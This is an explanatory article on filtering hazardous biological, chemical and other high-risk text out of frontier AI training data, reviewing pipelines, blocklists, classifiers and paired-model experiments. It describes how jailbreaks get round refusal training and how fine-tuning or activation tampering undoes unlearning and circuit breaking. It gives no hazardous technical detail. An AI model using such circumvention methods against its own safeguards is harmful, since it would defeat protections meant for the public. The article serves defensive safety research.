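# Filtering High-Risk Content from the Training Data of Frontier AI Models

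## What data curation is and why it starts before training

Data curation means choosing, cleaning and weighting the data a machine-learning model learns from. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, learn from trillions of words of text, much of it copied from the public web. Developers curate mainly to improve the model, but some also remove text that could make it dangerous, such as detailed accounts of how to make a virus more contagious. They hope that a model that never read such text cannot pass on its contents. In its guidance on frontier AI safety, the UK government asks developers to check their training data for this kind of risk.

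### How developers train a frontier model

A language model starts as a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, with random values. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct token a little more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and some ability to reason. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Starting again is therefore expensive if the developer later finds a mistake in the data filter.

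Few developers publish what goes into each stage. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence does so in its report *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents a family of six models. The team pretrained the largest, which has 375 billion parameters, on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. About 10 trillion tokens of the family's pretraining data are synthetic, meaning that software, mostly other language models, produced them. Synthetic data complicates any filter because a model without safeguards could write hazardous text that ends up in the next model's training data, as Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024) point out in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*.

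Annealing, or mid-training, comes next. The model still predicts tokens, but developers give more weight to high-quality and specialised text. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) applies it to any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training. The amount of data varies widely. The K2 Team used about 1.9 trillion tokens, an eighth of the pretraining total, and moved the mix towards long documents, reasoning, code and records of AI agents at work. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes another open model, reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens but mid-training on only 100 billion, with a further 50 or 100 billion to adapt the model to long documents.

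Post-training then turns the result into a usable assistant. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller dataset, typically of requests paired with good answers. Customers can often do the same through a developer's service, and anyone who has the weights can do it themselves. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer supplies the tasks and a way to score them, while the model writes most of the text it learns from. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can happen in either order. For its largest model, the K2 Team trained five specialist versions by reinforcement learning, merged them, and then fine-tuned the merged model on roughly 330 billion tokens.

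A model also receives data while it is in use, when a user pastes in a document or a search tool fetches one. Hausenloy and colleagues count this retrieval as part of the data supply chain. The retrieved data does not change the model's weights, and a filter on training data does not screen it.

### Better data and safer data

Most curation is about quality. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines a high-quality text as one that, when used for training, brings a particular model, at that point in its training, closer to the developer's objective. Developers can't measure this directly for billions of documents, so they use proxies. Some are simple rules, such as requiring words to average between three and ten characters, or limiting duplicated lines to 30% of a page. Others are classifiers, small models that score text for a property such as educational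 value. The K2 Team ran three quality classifiers over 7.75 billion web documents and kept each document's highest score, so a high score from one classifier was enough. It also kept synthetic mathematics with wrong answers, reasoning that a few bad tokens among thousands of sound ones do little damage.

Filtering for risk has a different purpose and can remove documents that a quality filter would keep. A classifier for educational value should favour an expert, clearly written review of how viruses pass between mammals, but a hazard filter may be meant to remove it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a model, offers faint evidence of this overlap. Its keyword filter flagged 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the more specialised documents used for annealing. A developer who filters only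 the pretraining data may therefore let the same material back in during annealing, in a more concentrated form.

There are several kinds of high-risk content, and the reasons for removing them differ. Most discussions of frontier models focus first on hazardous technical knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and methods of attacking computer systems. Much of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it has both beneficial and harmful uses. Developers must remove child sexual abuse images regardless of what a model might learn from them, because possessing them is a crime in most countries. O'Brien and colleagues cite several audits that found harmful and abusive content in widely used training datasets.

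Personal data, such as home addresses or medical details, puts the people it describes at risk, because models memorise some passages and attackers can extract them. The K2 Team strips personal information from web pages in the same pipeline that cleans and scores them. Toxic text (hatred, harassment, threats) can make a model offensive. The final category is text that may teach bad conduct, such as stories in which an AI system deceives the people in charge of it. Such text could contribute to misalignment, where a model behaves in ways its developer did not intend. Hausenloy and colleagues treat misalignment separately from misuse by a malicious person.

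### What a filter aims at and how to score it

These kinds of content affect both a model's capabilities and its propensities. A capability is something the model is able to do, such as explain how to grow a given virus in a laboratory. A propensity is something it tends to do, such as insult a rude user, which requires no special knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works much better on knowledge than on propensities. They reason that precise facts come from a small share of documents, so removing those documents leaves a gap in the model's knowledge, whereas a habit of being rude or complying with harmful requests can develop from almost any text. They offer this hypothesis partly to reconcile their results with those of *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), in which models sometimes became easier to trick after training on cleaner text. Hausenloy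 and colleagues raise the related difficulty that a model may need to have seen racist text to recognise racism.

When filtering knowledge, researchers call what they want to keep out of the model the forget domain, and what they want to leave intact the retain domain. The word "forget" comes from work on models that had already learned the material. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) chose medicine as the forget domain and treated biology as the closest part of the retain domain. Medicine is harmless, but they used it as a stand-in because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. Biology makes a good test because it is so close to medicine, and neighbouring subjects are harder for a filter to spare than distant ones such as philosophy.

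Two figures describe how well a filter sorts text:

- Recall is the share of all hazardous text that the filter catches.
- Precision is the share of the removed text that was in fact hazardous.

Suppose a collection of 10,000 documents contains 100 hazardous ones, and a filter removes 400 documents, 90 of them hazardous. Its recall is 90/100, or 90%. Its precision is 90/400, or 22.5%, because it also removed 310 harmless documents. Classifiers assign text a score, and the developer removes text that scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier could work well at a low threshold, given enough pretraining. Whether higher recall justifies losing more harmless documents depends on what those documents contain.

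### The argument for filtering, and where it is open to doubt

Models acquire their knowledge from texts that a developer can identify. Once a model has the knowledge, later training mostly hides it. A developer who wants to keep certain knowledge out of a model should therefore remove the texts that contain it before pretraining begins.

Experiments give the first premise some direct support. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier to find harmful CBRN text and trained models from scratch without it. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell, while useful abilities survived. However, a model may generalise from harmless text and work out what the filter removed. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early language model that learned basic French although its developers had trained it on English documents, because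 those documents contained scraps of French, such as quotations. The knowledge did come from identifiable text, but the passages were much smaller than a document, and a filter that judges whole documents would have had to discard a lot of English to remove them.

Filtering is harder when no hazardous passage exists and the model combines ordinary chemistry and biology for itself. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that some abilities may not trace back to particular examples. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) note more generally in *DETER* that a filter relies on an estimate of which documents teach the forbidden subject, and that the remaining documents can still teach it. How serious this is must depend on the subject, since a model may well deduce a general principle but can hardly deduce the result of a particular experiment.

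The second premise has stronger evidence. Developers have two main ways of dealing with knowledge a model already has. Refusal training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests, but users get round it with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to avoid a refusal. Unlearning aims to remove the knowledge itself. One unlearning method pushes the model's internal activity towards a random pattern on hazardous text while keeping it steady on other text.

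O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers can consistently undo existing protections of this sort within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, often fewer. They also found that circuit breaking, a method that scrambles the model's processing of hazardous text, soon stopped working even when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. A common explanation is that safety fine-tuning changes the model only superficially and leaves its underlying abilities in place. Rathi and Radford conclude that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a pretrained model has it.

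The argument so far assumes that the danger lies in what a model's weights store, but a model can also use documents that someone supplies at the time of use. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can find the right paper gains little from the model. That seems fair for a single clear abstract, but less convincing when the task is to make sense of fifty papers that disagree.

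Filtering should protect a model for longer than refusal training or unlearning, because an attacker has to teach the model the missing knowledge rather than uncover what it already has. Teaching it takes suitable text and some expertise in choosing that text. The questions and accompanying datasets for WMDP, a public test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction, cost over $200,000, even though they are deliberately harmless proxies. O'Brien and colleagues measured more than ten times as much resistance from filtering as from the best methods applied after training. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, however, a filtered model of a billion parameters needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered one.

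Even a durable filter has a drawback, because much of the text at issue is dual-use. A paper that helps someone build a weapon may also help someone design vaccines, and filtering it out deprives both. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep the sensitive material in a separate database and let the model consult it only when serving trusted users. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) mentions an alternative technique that produces two models, one with the dual-use capability for trusted users and one without it, whereas filtering produces only the second.

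### The people a filter might stop

How much this matters depends on who is trying to get the knowledge. One adversary is the user of a hosted model, which runs on the company's computers. This user can send requests and read replies. The company can screen both, keep records, close accounts and tighten its rules quickly.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how heavily a developer can rely on such controls. The two products have the same weights. Fable is for the general public and has safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks, while Mythos relaxes some of these safeguards for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic judges that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, so preventing this misuse by ordinary users depends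 mostly on safeguards outside the model. Filtering the training data would add a second layer of protection, because a jailbreak cannot extract information that the model does not contain.

The other adversary has the model's weights, either because the developer published them as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter, or because someone stole them. The developer's controls no longer apply. The adversary can retrain the model in private, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The only remaining safeguard is what the model learned, or did not learn, in training, so the case for filtering is strongest here.

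Filtering is still not a complete defence. O'Brien and colleagues observe that anyone able to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands, so the likely obstacle is the supply of high-quality hazardous text. None of the defences they tested held when they combined fine-tuning with documents in the prompt.

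## How a filter for hazardous text is built

A hazard filter is usually one step in a longer pipeline that turns a crawl of the web into training text. The earlier steps determine how much specialist science reaches the filter and how many documents it must process. The order varies between developers, but they typically choose sources, remove duplicates, apply simple rules and score quality, then run a blocklist of hazardous terms and a hazard classifier. Finally, they set a threshold and replace the text they removed.

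### Sources, duplicates and simple rules

The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a data pipeline in unusual detail. The team trained Beam, an open-weight model, on 23.8 trillion tokens. General web pages made up 40% of the tokens, code 35%, and science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) 24%. Much of the material came from PDF files, which the team converted to text with software that reads page images. A hazard filter has to cover text from PDFs as well as crawled web pages, because scientific papers are often PDFs. O'Brien and colleagues found that most of the annealing documents their filters removed came from a collection of academic papers.

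The Reflection Team started with 245 billion web pages. It computed a short fingerprint of each page's text and kept one page per fingerprint, which left 97 billion. Changing a single character produces a different fingerprint, so near-copies need another method. To find them, the team split each document into overlapping runs of tokens and condensed these into a compact signature. When two signatures were similar, it generally counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions separating the documents, and dropped the lower-ranked document if there were few enough. This cut the text from 111 trillion tokens to 53 trillion, not counting pages in other languages. Removing duplicates leaves a hazard filter less text to check, and any hazardous document the filter misses appears fewer times in the training data.

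Simple rules remove even more. *Olmo 3* used them to cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion before most of its deduplication, which then left 9.7 billion. However, common rules work better on ordinary prose than on technical writing. The Reflection Team tested a standard set on the mathematics, code and STEM pages in its final dataset and found that the rules would have discarded 80–88% of the tokens in each group, presumably because formulas and code don't resemble ordinary sentences.

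The team therefore sorted pages by subject first and developed separate rules for each. It rated each candidate rule by its efficiency, which is the rise in average quality divided by the share of tokens removed. For example, a rule that removes 5% of the tokens and raises the average from 1.5 to 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 4 has an efficiency of 0.1/0.05, or 2. Random removal has an expected efficiency of zero. The team applied the most promising rule, measured the candidates again on the remaining text, and repeated this until further removal was no longer worthwhile.

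The effect on the balance of subjects was large. The totals below also include mathematics and code pages.

| Stage | General English (trillion tokens) | STEM (trillion tokens) | STEM share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After sorting by subject | 100.8 | 6.9 | 6% |
| After removing near-copies | 47.0 | 4.0 | 8% |
| After simple rules | 14.9 | 3.4 | 17% |
| After quality classifiers | 6.7 | 2.3 | 24% |

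General English text lost 93% of its tokens before reaching the hazard filter, while STEM text lost only 67%. That is good for a model meant to reason about science, but it means the hazard filter receives a much higher concentration of technical text.

### Why quality classifiers favour science

Two open classifiers from 2024, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, are still common points of comparison. FineWeb-Edu used a large language model to rate web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a much smaller model, with 110 million parameters, to reproduce the ratings, because running the large one over the whole web would cost too much. The FineWeb-Edu dataset keeps pages that score at least 3, and *DAiSy* (2026), a study of how to select data during training, uses the same cut-off for its baseline. The DCLM classifier is simpler and uses words and pairs of neighbouring words to favour text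 that resembles a reference collection consisting mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

Such selection can greatly reduce the amount of training a model needs. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that a model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of mostly academic subjects, after 38 billion tokens. A model trained on the next-best dataset needed 300 billion tokens to reach a similar score.

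Text that explains something scores high on an educational rating, and it is far more common in some subjects than in others. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) labelled a web corpus of 200 billion tokens by topic and format, then used two classifiers, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, to each select the 30 billion highest-scoring tokens. Science and technology rose from 4.1% of the text to 15.8% with FineWeb-Edu and 8.4% with DCLM. Academic writing rose from 2.7% to 9.7% and 4.9%, respectively, and health from 6.5% to 14.3% and 7.6%.

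They also tested how much of the benefit came from this shift alone by picking documents at random, but in the same proportions of topic and format that FineWeb-Edu had produced. A model trained on this mixture achieved 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average gain. The figure for DCLM was 35%, so DCLM's gain seems to depend more on choosing particular documents within a subject.

Rathi and Radford used FineWeb-Edu to get enough biomedical text, because even their largest models did poorly on medical tests after training on the ordinary FineWeb data. Neither study measured hazardous text, and "science and technology" is a broad label. But if detailed virology papers pass the classifier as often as other academic writing, their share of the training data would more than triple.

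Quality classifiers also respond to style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, used a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in Wikipedia's style without changing the information. They scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu and two related classifiers. Depending on the classifier, about 5–7% of the pages failed at a threshold of 3 before the rewrite and passed after it. A hazard classifier could overlook dangerous instructions because they appear in a chatty forum post instead of a journal article.

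Newer pipelines are designed to correct for these preferences. *GneissWeb* (2025) adjusts its quality filters for science, education, technology and medicine, where scores follow a different pattern from the rest of the web. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) found that FineWeb-Edu and DCLM shared only 368 of their top 1,000 websites, so it combines several classifiers. The Reflection Team trained its own classifier and tested it on difficult cases, including well-written documents on taboo subjects. It ranked a good document above a bad one 91% of the time, compared with 65% for DCLM, 52% for FineWeb-Edu and 50% for random guessing.

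Some developers have also moved away from a single cut-off. The Reflection Team divided its English web text into twenty quality tiers, discarded the bottom eleven, and repeated the best text about twice. If a hazard filter misses a document in the top tier, the model will therefore train on it about twice.

### A blocklist followed by a classifier

Ordinary pipelines often include a basic safety step. *AICC* (2025) describes a web corpus whose filters include blocklists of web addresses and keywords. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports blocking known malicious sites and using a classifier for sensitive content. Neither paper's safety step is specific to weapons.

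O'Brien and colleagues built their filter from the datasets that accompany WMDP, which include 24,453 papers on biology that could be relevant to weapons and 66,360 on biology in general. After setting some papers aside for testing, they gave 15,231 of the first group to Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model. For each paper, the model listed scientific terms unlikely to appear in ordinary text, and in a second pass it checked whether each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. The researchers then dropped terms that were too common in general biology, which left a blocklist of 6,178 terms.

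Many of the filter's terms are common in laboratory work, such as "bioinformatics" and "firefly luciferase", an enzyme that makes cells glow. A single match is therefore weak evidence of hazardous content, so the filter escalates a document only if it contains at least two of the terms. In the pretraining data, 91.58% of documents passed this stage without needing a further check. Looking up words takes little computation and does not require specialised chips.

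A classifier then scores the escalated documents. O'Brien and colleagues used ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that can read 8,192 tokens at once, and trained it on 198,184 labelled documents, about a third of them hazardous. Almost all the original examples were scientific papers, so a classifier trained on them alone might have learned to recognise papers instead of hazards. The researchers used three remedies:

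- They had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles.
- They added papers on other subjects, such as economics and law, as harmless examples.
- They had Llama label about 75,000 ordinary web documents that the blocklist had escalated.

When a document is too long for the classifier to read at once, the classifier scores it in pieces, and the filter removes the whole document if any piece scores above the threshold. This helps catch hazardous passages in long, otherwise harmless documents, but it also gives long documents more chances to trigger a false alarm.

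On test documents derived from the WMDP papers, the blocklist had a recall of 98% and a precision of 58%. Precision fell to 44% when the test included ordinary web documents. It would probably be even lower on the web, since about 36% of the test documents were hazardous, far more than one would expect there. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure accuracy on the real training data because labelling enough of it would be very difficult, but they read samples and concluded that false positives were probably common.

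The complete two-stage filter used 0.83% as much computation as training the model, and a full run took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips. Roughly 70% of the filter's computation went to preparing labelled examples and training the classifier, which a developer does only once. The computation needed to run the classifier depends on the amount of text, while the computation needed to train the model also grows with the model's size. Filtering should therefore take an even smaller share for a larger model trained on the same data.

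### Why rare hazards cause many false alarms

The blocklist saves computation, and it can also greatly improve precision. Take a corpus of 1 billion documents, of which 0.1%, or 1 million, are hazardous. A classifier catches 95% of the hazardous documents and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That sounds accurate, but 1% of 999 million is almost 10 million harmless documents, over ten times the number of hazardous ones caught. In general:

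precision = (h × r) / (h × r + (1 − h) × f)

Here h is the share of documents that are hazardous, r is recall, and f is the share of harmless documents that are flagged. f has to be very small when h is very small.

A blocklist placed first might escalate 98% of the hazardous documents and 8% of the harmless ones, close to what O'Brien and colleagues reported for theirs.

| | Classifier alone | Blocklist, then classifier |
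|---|---|---|
| Documents the classifier reads | 1 billion | 80.9 million |
| Hazardous documents removed | 950,000 | 931,000 |
| Harmless documents removed | 9,990,000 | 799,200 |
| Precision | about 9% | about 54% |
| Hazardous documents missed | 50,000 | 69,000 |

Precision rises sixfold and the classifier processes less than a tenth of the corpus. But the filter misses 19,000 more hazardous documents, because the classifier runs only on documents that the blocklist flags.

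The calculation assumes that the two stages make independent errors, so the classifier is equally likely to wrongly flag harmless documents with and without blocked terms, and equally likely to miss hazardous documents with and without them. This is probably too optimistic, because a news report about an epidemic can contain several blocked terms and also be wrongly flagged by the classifier. In the worst case, every harmless document that the classifier wrongly flags also contains blocked terms, so the blocklist prevents no false alarms and precision stays at about 9%. The number of misses depends less on this assumption and must lie between 50,000 and 70,000.

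### Anthropic's comparison of six methods

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic compared six ways of recognising CBRN text. The method that needed the least compute scored each document by how densely it used names from a list associated with CBRN hazards. The next least demanding was a fastText classifier, which, like DCLM's, looks at words and pairs of words. Two other methods relied on a "constitution", a written description of what counts as harmful. In one, the researchers fine-tuned a small language model on labelled examples. In the other, they gave the constitution to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, and prompted it to flag documents that violated the constitution.

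The last two methods were versions of holdout loss. This compares how well two models predict the same document: a general model and a "canary" model that specialises in harmful CBRN text. The researchers made the canary either by fine-tuning a model on harmful documents or by placing such documents in its prompt. The score can be written as

score = loss of the general model − loss of the canary

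where loss measures how badly a model predicts the text. The comparison matters because some text, such as a standard copyright notice, is easy for any model to predict. Only text that is much easier for the canary gets a high score. The method needs no explicit definition of harm, but it does require a collection of harmful documents and two models to score every text. Chen and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for this as well, which made it expensive.

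The researchers had no labelled documents for testing, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered harmless chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, and a version of the model without refusal training answered questions from WMDP. They compared all the methods except the list of names by F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R). The prompted classifier scored highest at 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned one at 0.94.

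Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over the entire pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so Chen and colleagues used the small fine-tuned classifier for the full scan. They then combined it with either the list of names or the prompted classifier, and trained models on the filtered data. Adding the list brought no consistent improvement, perhaps because the fine-tuned classifier already caught most of the same documents. Adding the prompted classifier made the filter slightly worse, as the resulting models scored a little higher on the test of harmful knowledge.

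Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons: real web documents differ from the synthetic ones, and harm may be too nuanced to define in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn from examples. The test was also easy in one important way, because each document answered either a harmless or a harmful question. A real document may be a long review with one hazardous paragraph, or may discuss a dangerous pathogen without giving any useful detail.

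Another problem is that hazardous text is rare. The classifier from the worked example would have an F1 score of 0.97 on a test with equal numbers of hazardous and harmless documents, but only 0.16 on the corpus of 1 billion documents. A high score on a small synthetic test is therefore weak evidence of how well a filter will perform on the web.

How the classifiers were combined may also matter. Chen and colleagues call the combination a "2-step classifier", which suggests that the prompted model reviewed only the documents the fine-tuned model had flagged. If so, it could not catch hazardous documents that the fine-tuned model had missed, and any hazardous document it cleared would return to the training data.

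Tests that took little compute worked better for the Reflection Team, ranking its quality classifiers in the same order as experiments with trained models did. This may be because one of the tests used a sample of natural web documents. The team still treated the training experiments as the main evidence.

### Setting the threshold and replacing the text

The same score can mean different things in different classifiers, so thresholds vary widely between filters and cannot be compared directly. Chen and colleagues chose 0.939 after trying a range of thresholds and comparing the trained models' harmful and useful knowledge at each. O'Brien and colleagues used 0.0105, which removed about 5% of the annealing documents; a threshold of 0.5 would have removed only 2%. They were willing to discard more harmless text in order to catch more of the hazardous text.

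Rathi and Radford usually chose the threshold with the highest F1 score, which gives precision and recall equal weight. That suits a research comparison, but a developer who thinks missing one hazardous document could do more harm than losing a hundred harmless ones should choose a lower threshold.

Removing text also leaves less to train on, so in an experiment a filtered model could perform worse simply because it was trained on less data. Chen and colleagues avoided this by drawing the filtered dataset from a larger pool, so that the filtered and unfiltered models received the same number of documents. O'Brien and colleagues went through their filtered data slightly more than once to reach the same number of tokens.

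For annealing, they also replaced removed documents with others that the blocklist had escalated to the classifier and the classifier had cleared. This kept the amount of scientific text roughly constant, so that a lower score on hazardous biology would not merely reflect less exposure to science. However, the replacements include any hazardous documents that the classifier wrongly cleared, which gives those mistakes more weight in training.

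## Experiments that remove whole documents before pretraining

The most direct way to find out what a filter does is to train two models that differ only in their data, one on the full dataset and one on what the filter leaves. This takes a lot of compute because every comparison needs complete pretraining runs. Two groups published such comparisons in August 2025, one at Anthropic and the other a collaboration between EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute.

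### Anthropic's paired models

Chen and colleagues pretrained pairs of models from scratch, at a size they describe only as medium. They measured harmful knowledge with four-choice WMDP questions, on which random guessing would score about 25%. The unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8% (both ±0.4 points).

That is a drop of 2.9 percentage points, which Chen and colleagues report as a 33% reduction. They count only the part of each score that exceeds guessing:

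relative score = (filtered accuracy − 25%) / (unfiltered accuracy − 25%) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model kept about 67% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, a reduction of about 33%. Subtracting the guessing rate makes sense because a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of the questions right. But when the remainder is small, small errors in accuracy can change the calculated reduction a lot. The reduction would be 25% if both accuracies moved by 0.4 points in the direction less favourable to the filter, and 41% if they moved by the same amount in the other direction.

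A bigger problem is that the unfiltered model knew few of the answers. If a model either knows an answer or picks one at random, the unfiltered model's score of 33.7% means that it knew 11.6% of the answers, and the filtered model's 30.8% means that it knew 7.7%. The experiment shows that a filter can reduce harmful knowledge, but it is weak evidence of what the same filter would do to a model that knows most of the answers.

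To measure useful knowledge, Chen and colleagues used harmless chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, MMLU as a whole, and tests of mathematics, prose and code. They scored prose and code by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The relative score for these two tests is 2 minus the ratio of the filtered model's perplexity to the unfiltered model's, so 1 means no change. If filtering raised perplexity from 10 to 10.2, the score would be 2 − 1.02, or 0.98.

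At the chosen threshold, none of these scores fell significantly. The mathematics results were noisier, with filtering lowering scores at some thresholds and raising them at others. Filtering too aggressively mainly lowered scores in chemistry and biology, the harmless subjects closest to the removed text. Because Chen and colleagues chose the threshold using these same tests, it may look slightly better than it would on new questions.

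They did not test whether further training could restore the lost knowledge.

### Larger models trained without hazardous biology

O'Brien and colleagues tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens, with 500 billion of web text in pretraining and 50 billion in annealing. Half of the annealing data was more web text, and about 30% was academic material, mostly scientific papers and Wikipedia. They included more science than the recipe they loosely followed because they wanted the unfiltered model to do well on WMDP, so that a filter would have something to remove. Training one model took about five days on 128 high-end chips, and the computing contract for all the pretraining cost $476,000.

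The strong filter used only the blocklist and discarded every document it flagged, which removed 8.42% of documents in pretraining and 9.36% in annealing. The weak filter did the same in pretraining but added the classifier in annealing, which roughly halved the share removed there. The two filters therefore differed only during annealing, the last eleventh of training.

Before comparing the models, O'Brien and colleagues had to repair the test. WMDP has 1,273 biology questions, and always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Their unfiltered model scored 53%, so the raw score said little about what it knew. They made two better versions:

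- **Without shortcuts.** Three other language models saw the answers but not the questions, and still scored between 50% and 55%. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the 405 questions that all three got right, which left 868.
- **Cloze.** The model never sees the four answers together. The researchers calculate how probable the model finds each answer as a continuation of the question, adjust for length, and count the most probable one as its choice. They dropped 197 questions that make no sense in this form, such as those with "Both A and C" as an option, which left 1,076.

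The unfiltered model got 73% of the shortcut questions right but 43% of the others. The table compares it with four filtered models. The four general tests are MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | WMDP without shortcuts | WMDP cloze | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
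| Blocklist | Blocklist (the strong filter) | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier (the weak filter) | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

Every filter brought the cloze score close to the 25% expected from guessing, but the filtered models stayed well above that level on the multiple-choice version. By Chen and colleagues' formula, the weak filter removed half of the advantage over guessing on multiple choice and 84% of it on cloze. The results probably differ because a model that sees all four answers can rule some out without knowing the right one. The repair removed only the questions that three other models could all guess.

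The differences between the filters are too small to rank them. Each multiple-choice score is based on 868 questions, so chance alone makes it uncertain by about 1.6 points. The fall from 43% to about 35% is much larger than that.

Filtered models might also score badly on WMDP because the filter removed multiple-choice questions from their training data, leaving them less used to the format. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on almost 99,000 multiple-choice questions from other subjects. Both gained about two points on WMDP, and the gap between them stayed the same.

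### The cost to other knowledge

The general scores hardly changed. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the weak filter barely lowered it. The weak filter raised the four-test average by nearly two points, but almost entirely because of LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. LAMBADA scores also rose by 8 to 10 points when the researchers fine-tuned models on the multiple-choice questions, so the test seems to respond to things that have little to do with knowledge. On EleutherAI's blog, O'Brien and colleagues write that they were surprised how little harm discarding roughly a tenth of the data did. They now think that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much.

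Filtering is more likely to harm a model's knowledge of harmless biology, because that material is so close to the removed text. O'Brien and colleagues scored high-school and college biology separately from the rest of MMLU, leaving out virology and medical genetics, which overlap too much with WMDP. They describe the effect on all their general tests, including the biology one, as minor, but they claim no net loss only for abilities outside biology.

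Experiments by Glarou and Jaggi show the harm to a neighbouring subject more clearly. They removed medical documents amounting to 20% of the tokens in a web corpus, then measured how improbable the correct answers to various questions were under each model. At about a billion parameters, this measure rose by 1.27 for medicine, 0.44 for biology (about a third as much) and 0.03 for general subjects. Their filter removed a larger share of the data than O'Brien and colleagues' did, so the damage in a real case could be smaller. But a loss in one or two subjects can easily go unnoticed in the overall score on a test such as MMLU, which covers 57.

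### What the biology tests can and can't show

The test favoured the filter in one respect. O'Brien and colleagues built the filter from the papers that accompany WMDP, and WMDP's creators had used papers from that same collection to write the questions. The filter was therefore based on a very good description of what the test covered. A developer worried about real weapons has no such description and has to guess which facts matter.

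The questions are also only a proxy, because their format does not test whether a model can plan an experiment, interpret a photograph of a failed one or use software tools. A model could lose the facts and still have these skills, or know the facts and lack the skills.

Finally, the models were small and not especially capable. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the original WMDP biology questions, and spent the rest of their budget on filtering experiments. Their unfiltered model scored 43% on the version of the questions without shortcuts, while Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model of similar size, scored 65%. They also did not formally train the models as assistants. The results cover only one domain, one language-model design and text.

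### Further training on the missing subject

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which earlier tests had found to be the most tamper-resistant of the methods applied after pretraining. Circuit breaking adds small sets of trainable weights to several layers of a finished model. These are trained to keep the model's internal activity unchanged on harmless text and to make it orthogonal to the original activity on hazardous text, so that it points in an unrelated direction. The model then becomes incoherent as soon as it starts to process hazardous material. In a stronger variant, the researchers also disturb the internal activity during training in ways that bring out unwanted answers, and train the model to resist this.

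Before any tampering, circuit breaking and filtering performed about equally well, with circuit breaking slightly better on multiple choice and filtering slightly better on cloze. The difference appeared when O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on the hazard-related biology papers that accompany WMDP. This was a demanding test because the questions came from the same body of papers. They trained for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens, whereas the longest comparable test they found in earlier work stopped at 3,000 steps.

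All the models improved. The model with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small amount of training, while the filtered models still scored noticeably lower at the end. Fine-tuning on harmless text from Wikipedia undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. Companies routinely fine-tune open-weight models on their own documents, so they could unintentionally remove a safeguard that harmless fine-tuning undoes.

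Filtering did worse against tampering that directly manipulates the model's internal activity. The attack raised multiple-choice scores by a surprising amount but did not work on cloze questions. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it taught the models to guess well.

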